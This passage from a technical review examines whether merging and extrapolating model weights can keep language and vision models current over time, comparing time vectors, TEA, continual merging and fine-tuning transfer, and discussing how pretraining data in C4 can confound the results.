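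This calculation assumes that time moves the weights in a straight line. If each month's step goes in a new direction instead, the best coefficient is −E/(D + 2E), which is never above zero. The similarities between yearly time vectors fitted such a winding path better than a straight line, and the yearly cycle in monthly news is another reason why last month's direction may be wrong for next month. (The calculation is still only a rough guide, because errors carry over in sequential training and closer weights don't always perform better.)

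Another problem, according to Madaan and colleagues, is that many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. They illustrate this with synthetic data in which the true relationship between inputs and outputs changes smoothly, following a cubic curve over time. A linear model has only one best set of weights for each period. Those weights followed the curve, and extrapolating them worked. A small neural network fit each period's data just as well, but extrapolating its weights failed even though the underlying relationship changed predictably, because each round of training could settle on a different set of weights.

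### Why sequential fine-tuning helped

Starting every round from the previous checkpoint reduces this problem. Madaan and colleagues also trained a separate T5-small model for each month, all directly from the base, and every method did worse at predicting later news with these models. In a two-dimensional plot, the sequential checkpoints form a smooth path, while the separate models show no clear order. They conclude that extrapolation requires neighbouring checkpoints to be close together, though closeness alone is not enough.

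Sequential training also gives the model more text, however. After 50 months, the sequential model has learned from 50 months of news, while each separate model has learned from only one. When Nylund and colleagues trained T5-small on news in chronological order, its perplexity kept falling on every test year, including years it had already trained through. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the extra text rather than from a smoother path. The path is also smooth partly because each model starts where the last one stopped, so training on the months in shuffled order would probably give a fairly smooth path too.

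Madaan and colleagues also tried to estimate the direction of change more carefully. They fitted a single step to all the past checkpoints at once, with a penalty on its length. In a second version, they let the step grow with the distance into the future. Both versions did worse than the latest model. They argue that progress depends on explicit assumptions about how the data change, because without them the future can differ from the past in arbitrary ways.

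These results don't refute time analogies, which start from text written in the target year. But they show that an analogy's success isn't evidence that past weights alone indicate the direction of later change.

### Averaging with a forecast

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, report better results. Their method, TEA, makes the assumption that the data change smoothly and uses it in a cautious way:

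1. Train one model on the data from all past periods together.
2. Fine-tune it on each period in turn, from the latest back to the earliest, with a penalty on changes to important weights. The average of five checkpoints from each period is that period's expert.
3. Subtract the weights of the pooled model from each expert, and find up to ten directions in which the experts differ most.
4. Treat each expert's position along these directions as a point in a time series, and use a standard statistical forecast to predict where the next one would be.
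5. Average the experts, giving more weight to those closer to the predicted position.

If dᵢ is the distance from expert i to the prediction, its weight in the average is

αᵢ = (d_max − dᵢ)^r / Σⱼ(d_max − dⱼ)^r,

where d_max is the largest of the distances. Take three experts at distances 1, 2 and 4. With r = 1 their weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and with r = 5 they are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1. TEA therefore forecasts the future but never goes there. It uses the forecast only to decide how much each known period should count.

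Liu and colleagues tested it on seven benchmarks, including the four classification datasets above, by training on the earlier periods and testing on the rest. These are some of the accuracies (%):

| Model | HuffPost | Scientific papers | FMoW | Yearbook | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all past data | 71.50 | 52.38 | 59.76 | 88.46 | 72.66 |
| Expert for the latest period | 71.33 | 54.57 | 60.49 | 95.42 | 74.10 |
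| Equal average of all experts | 71.43 | 53.79 | 60.54 | 95.41 | 74.61 |
| TEA | 72.12 | 55.23 | 62.45 | 95.95 | 75.76 |

(The figures for FMoW are much higher than in the previous table because Madaan and colleagues also test models from the earliest years, when little data existed.)

TEA beats the pooled model by 3.1 points on average, but the expert for the latest period alone beats it by 1.4. This expert is the pooled model with extra training on the newest data. On the two text datasets, TEA beats the expert by only 0.8 and 0.7 points. The paper's headline gain of "up to 69%" is over an older forecasting method on a photograph dataset. TEA scored 67.4% on that dataset, the older method 39.8%, and ordinary training on all past data 63.9%.

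To test whether the order of the periods matters, Liu and colleagues shuffled the past periods and ran TEA again. Accuracy on Yearbook fell only from 95.95% to 95.47%, so nearly all of the gain there comes from averaging or from fine-tuning on separate periods, not from the forecast. On FMoW it fell from 62.45% to 60.85%, which removes more than half of the gain over the pooled model. They also reversed the weights, so that the experts furthest from the prediction counted most, and the result was worse than the pooled model. This is weak evidence for the forecast itself, because any rule that favours recent periods would probably also do worse when reversed.

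The forecast may add little on the shorter datasets. HuffPost has only four training years, so each time series has four points. A simple alternative would give older experts less weight. Liu and colleagues compare TEA with equal weights and with the latest expert alone, but not with age-based weights.

### Old data and the two verdicts

The methods differ in what they need and in how their inventors tested them:

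| | Time analogy | Taylor extrapolation | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the target period | unlabelled text, plus labels for tuning | none | none |
| Data from past periods | labels from one year and text from the same year | the latest period, plus older checkpoints | all past periods, or a sample of them |
| Assumption | changes in general text carry over to the task | the next step resembles the last | change is smooth |
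| Choice of coefficients | best score in the target year | best score in a rehearsal on the latest known period | a forecast, plus a setting r |
| Main baseline | the unedited old model | the latest model | one model trained on all past data |
| Can leave the range of known models | yes | yes | no |

TEA's tuning is less transparent than the rehearsal procedure. Liu and colleagues set r to 5 on four benchmarks, 1 on FMoW and 0.5 on the two sets of photographs, but they don't say what data they used to choose these values. They also split each dataset into past and future only once, whereas Madaan and colleagues repeat their test at every time step.

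The more important difference is access to old data. TEA's experts all start from a model trained on every past period, and the penalty keeps them close to it. Averaging works best under these conditions. Madaan and colleagues averaged checkpoints that had each just finished training on a different period, and only the order of training kept them close to one another.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version of TEA for data that arrive one period at a time. It trains a model sequentially, keeps a random 10% of the data from each period, and makes the experts from these samples at the end. This version beat plain sequential training on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. They also varied the sample size on four of the benchmarks. TEA was still ahead on all four with 5% of the old data, but with 1% it fell behind on three, including the scientific papers. As less old data is kept,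 TEA's results approach those of Madaan and colleagues, and the latest model becomes the safer choice.

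## Can merging keep a model current as new data arrive?

When data from a new period arrive, a developer can train the latest model on them, but the model then tends to forget some of what it learned earlier. Retraining from scratch on old and new data together avoids this but takes much more compute. Merging might avoid it with less compute than retraining, if a mixture of the old and new models keeps the skills of both. Madaan and colleagues found that their averages of successive checkpoints did worse than the latest checkpoint alone, but they never started the next round of training from an average.

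### Where to start and what to deploy

Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, describe the options in a framework called TIME. (The published version is Dziadzio, Udandarao and colleagues (2025).) Each time new data arrive, the developer chooses where training starts, which model to deploy, and what rule to use for merging. The first two choices are enough to tell the main methods apart:

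| Method | Training starts from | Model deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merging | base model | merge of all models so far |
| Sequential fine-tuning | latest model | latest model |
| Madaan and colleagues' averaging | latest model | average of all checkpoints so far |
| Moving average throughout | moving average | moving average |

They compared these options on FoMo-in-Flux, a benchmark of 63 image datasets introduced in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024). They trained a CLIP model with 150 million weights on 41 of the datasets, split into 20 successive tasks, and held out the other 22 to measure how well it retained its general abilities. The overall score is the geometric mean of the results on the two groups.

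Ordinary merging scored at most 54.6 across all the merging rules tested, including TIES and DARE. Sequential fine-tuning with replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks and from pretraining into the new data, scored 59.1. Adding replay to ordinary merging raised its score to 58.2, and giving more weight to recent models raised it to 58.9. That 0.7-point gain from weighting and the remaining 0.2-point gap to sequential fine-tuning are both smaller than the variation between runs, which was about one point.

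Udandarao and colleagues then tried eight combinations of starting point and deployed model. Using a moving average for both gave the best balance between learning and retention. With this setup, models merged under seven different rules learned the new tasks about equally well, differing no more than repeated runs of a single rule.

The algebra suggests why the rule matters so little. Let a be the moving average, θ_t the model after training on task t, and w the weight of the new model. Training started from a_(t−1), so the change it made is τ_t = θ_t − a_(t−1), and

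a_t = (1 − w)a_(t−1) + wθ_t = a_(t−1) + wτ_t.

For each new task, the developer trains the current model and keeps a fraction w of the change. After T tasks, the result is θ_pre + wΣτ_t. This has the same form as ordinary task arithmetic, but each vector τ_t is measured from the current model rather than the original base, so training can build on earlier updates instead of relearning the same things. TIES and similar rules resolve conflicts among vectors trained separately. They have little to resolve here because each merge adds a single vector to the model it came from.

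A larger w makes the model learn more and forget more. When Udandarao and colleagues allowed more training per task, the best w was smaller. They report results for the best w at each amount of training, but a developer would have to choose w before seeing the later tasks. Moving averages helped more in larger models, up to 1.4 billion weights. With averaging, these models learned about as much as they did with sequential fine-tuning and retained more.

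The advantage may not last indefinitely. The moving average was still the best choice with 50 tasks. According to the main text, this was also true with 100, but in the appendix, starting every run from the base and deploying a moving average has a better overall score. These experiments kept the w that worked best for 20 tasks. Since the total change is wΣτ_t, the same w can move a model much further from its base over 100 tasks, which may explain why it retained less.

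### A stream without much history

Tasks in FoMo-in-Flux arrive in a sequence that has little to do with dates. The main experiments mix concepts from different datasets at random. A picture of a particular car has the same correct label at the first step and the twentieth, so the model never has to replace an old answer with a new one. Remembering therefore always improves the scores, whereas a model that follows a changing world sometimes has to give up what it learned. Udandarao and colleagues also ran the datasets one at a time and reached the same conclusions, but that order isn't chronological either.

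In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) had already made this objection to most earlier benchmarks for continual learning. They built their own from 12.7 billion captioned pictures, dated from 2014 to 2022 by when each first appeared in a public web crawl. These data do change over time. For example, pictures of COVID-19 appear, and the "mask" category shifts from masquerade masks to surgical ones. OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on data up to 2020, was about 8% less accurate than newer models at matching pictures and captions from 2021–2022.

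Garg and colleagues trained CLIP year by year and compared several methods. What they call patching is the moving-average method from the table above, without replay. The table below gives results from one of their larger experiments. The last three columns show how often a model ranked the right match first, averaged over all the yearly models:

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Earlier years (%) | Same year (%) | Later years (%) |
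|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Patching | 45.8 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 40.9 |
| Replay of a limited sample | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| Replay of all old data | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| Retraining from scratch each year | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

The first four methods use the same amount of computing, and retraining uses about four times as much. Patching raises the score on earlier years by 2.6 points, while full replay raises it by 9.5. Even the limited sample, which never holds more than one year's worth of old data, does far better than patching. All five methods score about the same on later years, so merging and replay improve results on past data but not on future data.

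Patching also lost almost a point on the current year. Garg and colleagues chose the mixing weight based on performance on earlier years, which favours the older model. A developer who cares most about the present would give the newer model more weight, and would probably gain less on earlier years.

Merging and replay can also work together. *AIMMerging* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) merges repeatedly during training and uses stored examples to decide when. With this method, T5-large averaged 77.9 on a sequence of 15 text tasks, compared with 70.9 for replay alone and 81.8 for training on all the tasks together. The method also trains further on the stored examples at each merge, so merging may not explain the whole gain over replay. An earlier method that merges at fixed intervals scored 77.8, so choosing when to merge added almost nothing to the average.

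These were ordinary language tasks without dates. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides a dated stream of 2.9 trillion tokens for language models, drawn from 114 successive web crawls. It would be a good place to test whether adding merging to replay works better than replay alone on text that changes over time.

### When each merge feeds the next

Sometimes a developer has no control over the training, and other people publish models one at a time, all fine-tuned from the same base. In continual merging, the developer merges each new model into the result of the previous merge, without keeping the earlier models or their data.

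Plain averaging loses nothing this way, because a running average, like the one for checkpoints of a single run, always equals the average of all the models so far. More elaborate methods lose something because they need to compare separate task vectors, and the first merge combines the earlier ones. They then weigh the new task against all the old ones as if the old ones were a single task. Each merge also distorts the earlier updates a little more.

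Several methods from 2026 try to prevent this. Shin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation*, store a small record with the merged model that allows the next merge to recover the earlier updates. Their method, GS3R, works on each weight matrix separately:

1. Break the new task's update into components, each a rank-one matrix with its own input direction and output direction.
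2. Use the stored record to undo the distortion from the previous merge.
3. Sort the recovered components by task. Directions from one task are at right angles to each other, while directions from different tasks usually aren't, so the method can infer which belong together.
4. Keep the same number of components for every task, choosing the largest.
5. Adjust the directions so that all of them are at right angles, which reduces interference, and record the adjustment for next time.

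Shin and colleagues tested GS3R on CLIP models fine-tuned for different image tasks, averaging the results over ten random orders of arrival. OPCM is an earlier method that removes overlap between the new update and the old ones (accuracy in %):

| Model | ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | ViT-L/14, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.1 | 55.6 | 65.6 |
| Running average | 66.3 | 61.1 | 71.1 |
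| OPCM | 75.5 | 65.7 | 76.0 |
| GS3R | 82.7 | 72.7 | 82.7 |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 90.4 | 89.8 | 93.5 |

For ViT-B/32, GS3R keeps 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning with eight tasks but only half of it with 20. The record is about half the size of the model. A smaller version needs only 5% extra storage and scores 70.9% on the 20 tasks. However, each matrix has 256 components, so each of the 20 tasks gets only 12 or 13, and each new task reduces the share for the others. Results on language were better. After merging eight specialists made from Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, GS3R scored 83.7%, compared with 75.7% for the base model and 86.4% for the separate models.

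Giving every task an equal share makes sense when all the tasks still matter, but with yearly updates it would give 2016 as large a share as 2026. In *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging*, Lin and Kang (2026) let the user weight the tasks, so recent years could count for more. Their method moves gradually from the merged model towards the new one and uses 1,024 stored examples to avoid steps that raise the loss. It scored 79.6% on the eight tasks, about three points below GS3R, which needs no data. They also tested unequal weights but drew them at random, so nobody yet knows how well favouring recent years would work.

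### Moving an old vector onto a newer base

Developers also release new base models trained on more recent text. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old base then has to repeat the work or find a way to transfer it. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, add the task vector from the old base to the new one:

θ_new = θ_pre,new + (θ_ft,old − θ_pre,old).

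They tried this on Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1, in the versions with 8 billion weights. The vector comes from Llama 3.0 Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions. The tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), advanced science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval). Scores are in %:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
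| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 vector | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

The old vector clearly works on the new base, and Lin and colleagues emphasise the large gains over the Llama 3.1 base. But anyone who has the vector also has Llama 3.0 Instruct, and the resulting model clearly beats Llama 3.0 Instruct only at following instructions. The transfer keeps the old skills but shows little benefit from the newer base. None of these tests covers recent events, where a newer base should help most.

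Lin and colleagues tested transfer in three languages, and it beat both the fine-tuned old model and the unedited new model in only one, Malagasy. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Malagasy and added the resulting vector to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The edited model scored 32.3% on a general-knowledge test in Malagasy, compared with 30.8% for the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 and 27.6% for the unedited Llama 3.1. For Turkish, the edited model only matched the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. For Sinhala, it did slightly worse than the unedited Llama 3.1.

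The two bases must also be close enough. To test this, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. They then added the vectors from the first four to the last:

| Source of the vector | GSM8K score of the final checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|
| No vector | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, step 300,000 | 19.6 |
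| Stage 1, step 600,000 | 17.3 |
| End of stage 1, step 929,000 | 70.3 |
| Middle of stage 2 | 77.1 |
| Fine-tuning the final checkpoint itself | 75.5 |

Vectors from distant checkpoints ruin the model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of linear mode connectivity. The damaged model can still be a good starting point for more training. After further fine-tuning, the final checkpoint with the vector from step 300,000 scored 78.6%, three points more than with fine-tuning alone.

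This suggests a routine for regular releases in which developers add the latest vector to each new base, fine-tune briefly, and use the resulting vector for the next release. At the third OLMo 2 checkpoint, the model updated this way scored 67.0%, compared with 60.4% for fine-tuning that checkpoint from scratch. But by then the vector contained three rounds of training on the same data, so some of the gain may come from the repetition.

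### When an earlier checkpoint gives the better vector

In the OLMo 2 table, the vector from the middle of stage 2 did slightly better than fine-tuning the final checkpoint. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (October 2026) reported a similar result for OLMo 3 in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, where they added vectors to a finished model. They wanted to teach it hard mathematics problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. Fine-tuning it directly worked worst. It was better to fine-tune an earlier version and add a scaled copy of the resulting vector to the finished model, a method they call grafting. Each earlier stage of post-training (the training that turns a base model into a finished one) gave a better vector. The official base model gave a better one still, and checkpoints from 3,000 to 12,000 steps before the end of pretraining clearly beat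 the base.

Their explanation is that a model which has specialised in some tasks treats new data as more of the same. Suppose a network has one part for an old task and another for a new one, and it sends a share ε of the new task's signal through the old part. The gradient on the old part is then

ε/(1 − ε)

times as large as the gradient on the new part. If post-training raises ε from 5% to 20%, this ratio rises from about 0.05 to 0.25, so learning the new task disturbs the old one much more. In experiments with Qwen3, another model family, vectors trained on the base did change the finished model's most sensitive weights less than direct fine-tuning did. The last part of pretraining uses data that already resemble post-training, which may be why stopping slightly earlier helps.

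Going back far enough should fail, as it did with OLMo 2. Wu and colleagues tested only the last 12,000 steps, and the results did not improve steadily with distance. They measured success on about 100 held-out problems and compared the best results from many training settings, so the ranking of neighbouring checkpoints is uncertain.

Wu and colleagues also tested grafting on new facts, which is closer to keeping a model current. They invented 1,125 facts about 200 fictional entities, trained the base version of a small Qwen3 model on them, and added the resulting vector to the finished model. To protect old skills, they first removed the parts of the vector that would affect the model most, about 0.1% of its directions. The edited model answered 99.5% of reworded questions correctly and did at least as well as before on competition mathematics. Direct fine-tuning taught the facts equally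 well but made the model worse at mathematics. But both training sets included mathematics solutions, and they did not report how well other skills survived. The invented facts also did not contradict anything the model had already learned, unlike many real updates.

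## How can the base model's pretraining data confound an edit in time?

Wu and colleagues tested grafting on facts they had invented, so the base model could not have seen them in pretraining. Time vectors lack this safeguard. If fine-tuning on 2014 news makes a model better at 2014 news, it may have taught the model about 2014, or it may only have made the model more likely to use what it had already learned about 2014 in pretraining. Either process produces a vector that lowers perplexity on 2014 text.

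The base model's pretraining data is a confound because it could also produce the effect attributed to the edit. This matters most for interpolation, where Nylund and colleagues mixed models fine-tuned on the first and last years of a period and tested them on "unseen" years in between. Those years were unseen only in fine-tuning. Google had pretrained T5 on C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which comes from a copy of the public web that Common Crawl made in April 2019.

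| Experiment | Source of the labels or end-year models | Test years | Test years that C4 could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, news (WMT and NewsSum) | 2012 and 2016 | 2013–2015 | all |
| Interpolation, politicians' tweets (PoliAff) | 2015 and 2020 | 2016–2019 | all but most of 2019 |
| Time analogy, NewsSum | 2012 | 2013–2016 | all |
| Time analogy, PoliAff | 2015 | 2016–2020 | all but most of 2019 and all of 2020 |

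The study's overlap check did not cover C4, so T5's pretraining data may have included text from the test years, or even the test articles. C4 has about 156 billion tokens, while one year of the WMT training data has 47 million. If only 1% of C4 dated from 2014, it would contain more than 30 times as much text from that year as the 2014 fine-tuning data.

### How old is the text in C4?

It is hard to tell how much of C4 comes from each year because, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), its timestamps record when a document entered the collection, not when someone wrote it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) instead looked up when the Internet Archive first saved each page. From a sample of a million addresses, they estimated that 92% of the text dates from 2011 to 2019. Most of the rest is older, some of it by 10 to 20 years.

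These dates can be too late, because the Archive often finds a page months after its creation. They can also be too early, because a page can change after the Archive first records it. The Archive had records for only about 65% of the addresses.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tried another method in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They counted how often each year from 2000 to 2025 appears in the text. In versions of C4 collected in different years, the collection year came up often, and mentions dropped off quickly around five years before it. This is also a rough guide to when the text was written, since an article from 2016 may discuss plans for 2019.

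Dodge and colleagues give more direct evidence that C4 contains old news. They list the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera among its well-represented sources, and they found 15% of the test summaries from XSum, a news summarisation dataset, word for word in C4. They did not check for NewsSum.

Web crawls keep picking up old articles. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) searched 20 recent crawls for *New York Times* articles and collected 500 for every month from January 2016 to July 2020. It also examined RedPajama, a model trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data was older than 2023, mostly because of the web crawls, and the model's perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. The date of a crawl therefore limits how recent a model's knowledge can be, but much of that knowledge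 may be years older.

C4 almost certainly contains a lot of text from the years of the time-vector experiments, but none of these studies gives a reliable amount for a single year or shows whether C4 includes the WMT and NewsSum test articles. Cheng and colleagues' method could help with the yearly amounts. They measured a model's perplexity on text from each month and looked for the lowest point. Researchers could do the same with T5, before any fine-tuning, on news from 2012 to 2016, without access to the training data.

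### How the base can matter after it cancels out

Interpolating between two fine-tuned models cancels out the base model's weights, but both models still contain what the base learned. That knowledge alone can't explain why the mixture beats the two end-year models, because they contain it too. For the base to affect the size of the gain, its knowledge must interact with the edit.

One way this could happen is through forgetting. Suppose that three weights matter for 2014 news. The first follows a steady trend, with ideal values of 0 in 2012, 1 in 2014 and 2 in 2016. The other two store facts about 2014, and their ideal value is 1. A base that learned these facts in pretraining has 1 in both, and a base that did not has 0 in both. Fine-tuning sets the first weight correctly for its own year. As a side effect, fine-tuning on 2012 news resets the second weight to 0, and fine-tuning on 2016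 news does the same to the third. The error is the squared distance from the ideal weights for 2014, (1, 1, 1):

| Model | Base with 2014 text | Base without 2014 text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 2012 | (0, 0, 1), error 2 | (0, 0, 0), error 3 |
| Fine-tuned on 2016 | (2, 1, 0), error 2 | (2, 0, 0), error 3 |
| Average of the two | (1, 0.5, 0.5), error 0.5 | (1, 0, 0), error 2 |

Averaging reduces the error by 1.5 with the first base and by 1 with the second. So a third of the first base's gain comes from partly restoring facts that fine-tuning had damaged. Neither fine-tuning set contained those facts, and calculating the average doesn't use the base's weights. A researcher who has only the first base cannot separate the two parts of the gain.

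Something like this may have happened in the search experiments by Kim and colleagues, where interpolation recovered much of what fine-tuning had lost.

In a time analogy, the base usually stays in the formula. Writing out the vectors gives

θ_k = (1 − α₁ − α₂ + α₃)θ_pre + α₁θ_j + α₂θ_k^LM − α₃θ_j^LM.

With α = (1.4, 0.4, 0.2), the base model's coefficient is 1 − 1.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.6. Across the 324 combinations of α values that Nylund and colleagues tried, the coefficient ranges from −1.7 to 0.9, and it is zero in 18 of them.

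The base has a coefficient of −0.6, but the three fine-tuned models also contain the base, and their coefficients sum to 1.6. Whatever all four models have in common therefore keeps a total coefficient of 1, as it does in every other combination. This means the base's coefficient doesn't show how much its pretraining matters, and a value of −0.6 doesn't mean that the edit removes 60% of the base's knowledge.

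Scaling alone could also help because it mixes in the pretrained model. With α₂ and α₃ at zero, the edited model is (1 − α₁)θ_pre + α₁θ_j. If α₁ is 0.8, a fifth of the mixture is T5, which had trained on web text from as late as 2019. Moving a 2015 classifier towards T5 therefore moves it towards a model with more recent knowledge. This explanation works only when α₁ is below 1.

Even the angles between time vectors depend on the base. Suppose the models for 2012 and 2016 lie at 0 and 4 on a line. With a base at 1, their vectors are −1 and 3, which point in opposite directions, but with a base at −5, they are 5 and 9, which point in the same direction. The real vectors share a large common part that hides much of this effect, but their cosine similarities still describe the years relative to one particular base.

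### Can fine-tuning bring forward what a model already knows?

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Set the Clock* that a base model's pretraining data can confound an edit in time. They used Wikipedia tables to make 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, has pretraining data up to September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019.

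They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022, without mentioning a date. On new questions from different Wikipedia pages, the word overlap (F1 score) between its answers and the correct 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. Learning 5,000 answers doesn't teach a model the answers to unrelated questions, so most of the improvement must have come from knowledge gained in pretraining.

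Results from prompting support this reading. When Zhao and colleagues left the weights unchanged but gave the year in the question and added five examples, the score rose to 27.4, almost as high as with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also shift the model to an earlier year, as training on answers for 2010 raised its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original.

They also fine-tuned the model on answers from random years. This did not shift it towards the present, so learning the question format can't explain the result.

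So an edit made from one year's data can work largely by changing which parts of its existing knowledge the model uses. But Zhao and colleagues trained on short answers, while a time vector for WMT comes from 47 million tokens of news, which can teach a model many new facts and phrases. Their results make the confound plausible for time vectors but don't show how large it is.

### Four base models of different ages

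Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining data directly by varying its age and keeping everything else as similar as they could. They made four versions of C4, with cutoffs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and pretrained a 1.5-billion-weight language model on each. They then fine-tuned each model on data from different periods for five tasks from Luu and colleagues and tested it on every period.

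They adapted the measure of decay that Luu and colleagues had used for fine-tuning. Let S(p, f, t) be the score of a model with pretraining cutoff p and fine-tuning period f on test year t. If p* is the cutoff closest to the test year, then

D(p → t) = −[S(p, f, t) − S(p*, f, t)] × sign(p − t).

Both scores in the brackets use the same fine-tuning data and the same test, so only the base differs. As before, the slope of D gives the loss for each year of misalignment. They repeated the experiment with models of only 20 million weights. These are the losses in points per year:

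| Task | Fine-tuning misalignment, 1.5 billion weights | Pretraining misalignment, 1.5 billion weights | Pretraining misalignment, 20 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| News publisher | 5.63 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| News summaries | 2.91 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Politician's party | 4.93 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Names in tweets | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| AI conference | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Average | 2.84 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

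For the larger models, a one-year gap between the pretraining and test data lowers performance on average about a seventh as much as a one-year gap between the fine-tuning and test data. The effect is small but appears in all five tasks. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model before testing it, and even fine-tuning on data from the test period didn't fully compensate for pretraining on data from a different period.

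Performance falls more steeply when the test data are newer than the base model than when they are older. T5 is newer than all the news in the time-vector experiments, so they did not test the harder problem a developer faces when moving a model beyond its cutoff.

In the small models, the average effect is close to zero and the correlation with time is weak (0.07, versus 0.61 for the larger ones). Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use subtle differences between periods. Zhao and colleagues also found a larger effect in a larger model, with fine-tuning to 2022 adding 7.2 points for a model with 7 billion weights and 10.7 for one with 70 billion. The confound is therefore probably weakest for T5-small and strongest for T5-3B, which produced the main interpolation results. This could partly explain why time analogies worked better in the larger T5 models,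 though larger models are also easier to merge in general.

### How much does the base help with missing years?

The raw scores that Longpre and colleagues published for party classification come close to the situation in the interpolation experiments. Some of their models trained on tweets from 2014–2015 and others on tweets from 2020–2021. Averaging their accuracy over the years in between, 2016 to 2019, gives these results (in %):

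| Fine-tuning data | Base to 2013 | Base to 2016 | Base to 2019 | Base to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from 2014–2015 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| Tweets from 2020–2021 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| Tweets from the right period | 92.7 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 92.0 |

The 2013 base model's pretraining data includes no web text from any of the test years, while the 2019 base model's could include text from all of them. Replacing the 2013 base with the 2019 base raises accuracy by 2.4 points for the model fine-tuned on older tweets, but by only 0.3 points for the one fine-tuned on newer tweets. Fine-tuning on tweets from the right period raises accuracy by about 20 points. Longpre and colleagues pretrained each base only once, so even the 2.4-point gain could be partly due to chance.

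For this task, knowledge from pretraining is a poor substitute for fine-tuning data from the right years. T5's pretraining is therefore less likely to explain most of the eight-point gain from interpolation on PoliAff. But the table covers only end-year models. In the toy example, the base model's knowledge mattered most after averaging, and Longpre and colleagues did not average their models.

They had already trained all the models needed for a direct test. One could average the 2014–2015 and 2020–2021 models that share the 2013 base, test the result on 2016 to 2019, and repeat this with the 2019 base. If averaging gained as much with the 2013 base as with the 2019 base, the gain would not depend on pretraining text from the missing years, but if the gain mostly disappeared with the 2013 base, it would.

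### A model for each year of the web

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the base models are three years apart, and each was pretrained on all the earlier text as well. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (October 2026), Thomas, Block and Goldblum pretrained a separate model on each year of three large web collections: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. The collections all start in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025.

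In all three collections, documents became longer and easier to compress over time. The mix of topics and the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech moved further from those of 2013 almost every year. The average meaning of the documents also drifted, as measured by a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Over the whole period, the drift within one collection was about as large as the difference between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013.

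Some of this drift comes from changes in how the web was crawled rather than changes in the web itself. The largest one-year change came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover many more sites, and the number of sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A base model from 2016 and one from 2018 therefore differ in the sites they were trained on as well as in the events of those two years. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the estimated share of AI-generated text also rose sharply in the two collections that extend far enough to show it.

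The models have 411 million weights each and trained on 8.2 billion tokens. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model pretrained on year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting the test-year model's loss corrects for some years being harder to predict than others. In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the years. It was also greater when models were tested on later text than on earlier text, the same asymmetry that Longpre and colleagues found. The years are crawl years, and each crawl also contains older pages, so the experiment probably understates the difference between text written in different years.

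Thomas and colleagues did not fine-tune these yearly models on tasks, so they don't show whether the differences would remain after fine-tuning. They also compared base models that shared a cutoff but were trained on either all earlier web text or only the last five years of it. The models trained on five years of text usually had lower perplexity on the following year's web text and medical abstracts, but not on scientific papers from other fields. Two base models with the same cutoff can therefore differ in how well they predict text from a given year, so knowing the cutoff is not enough to estimate the confound.

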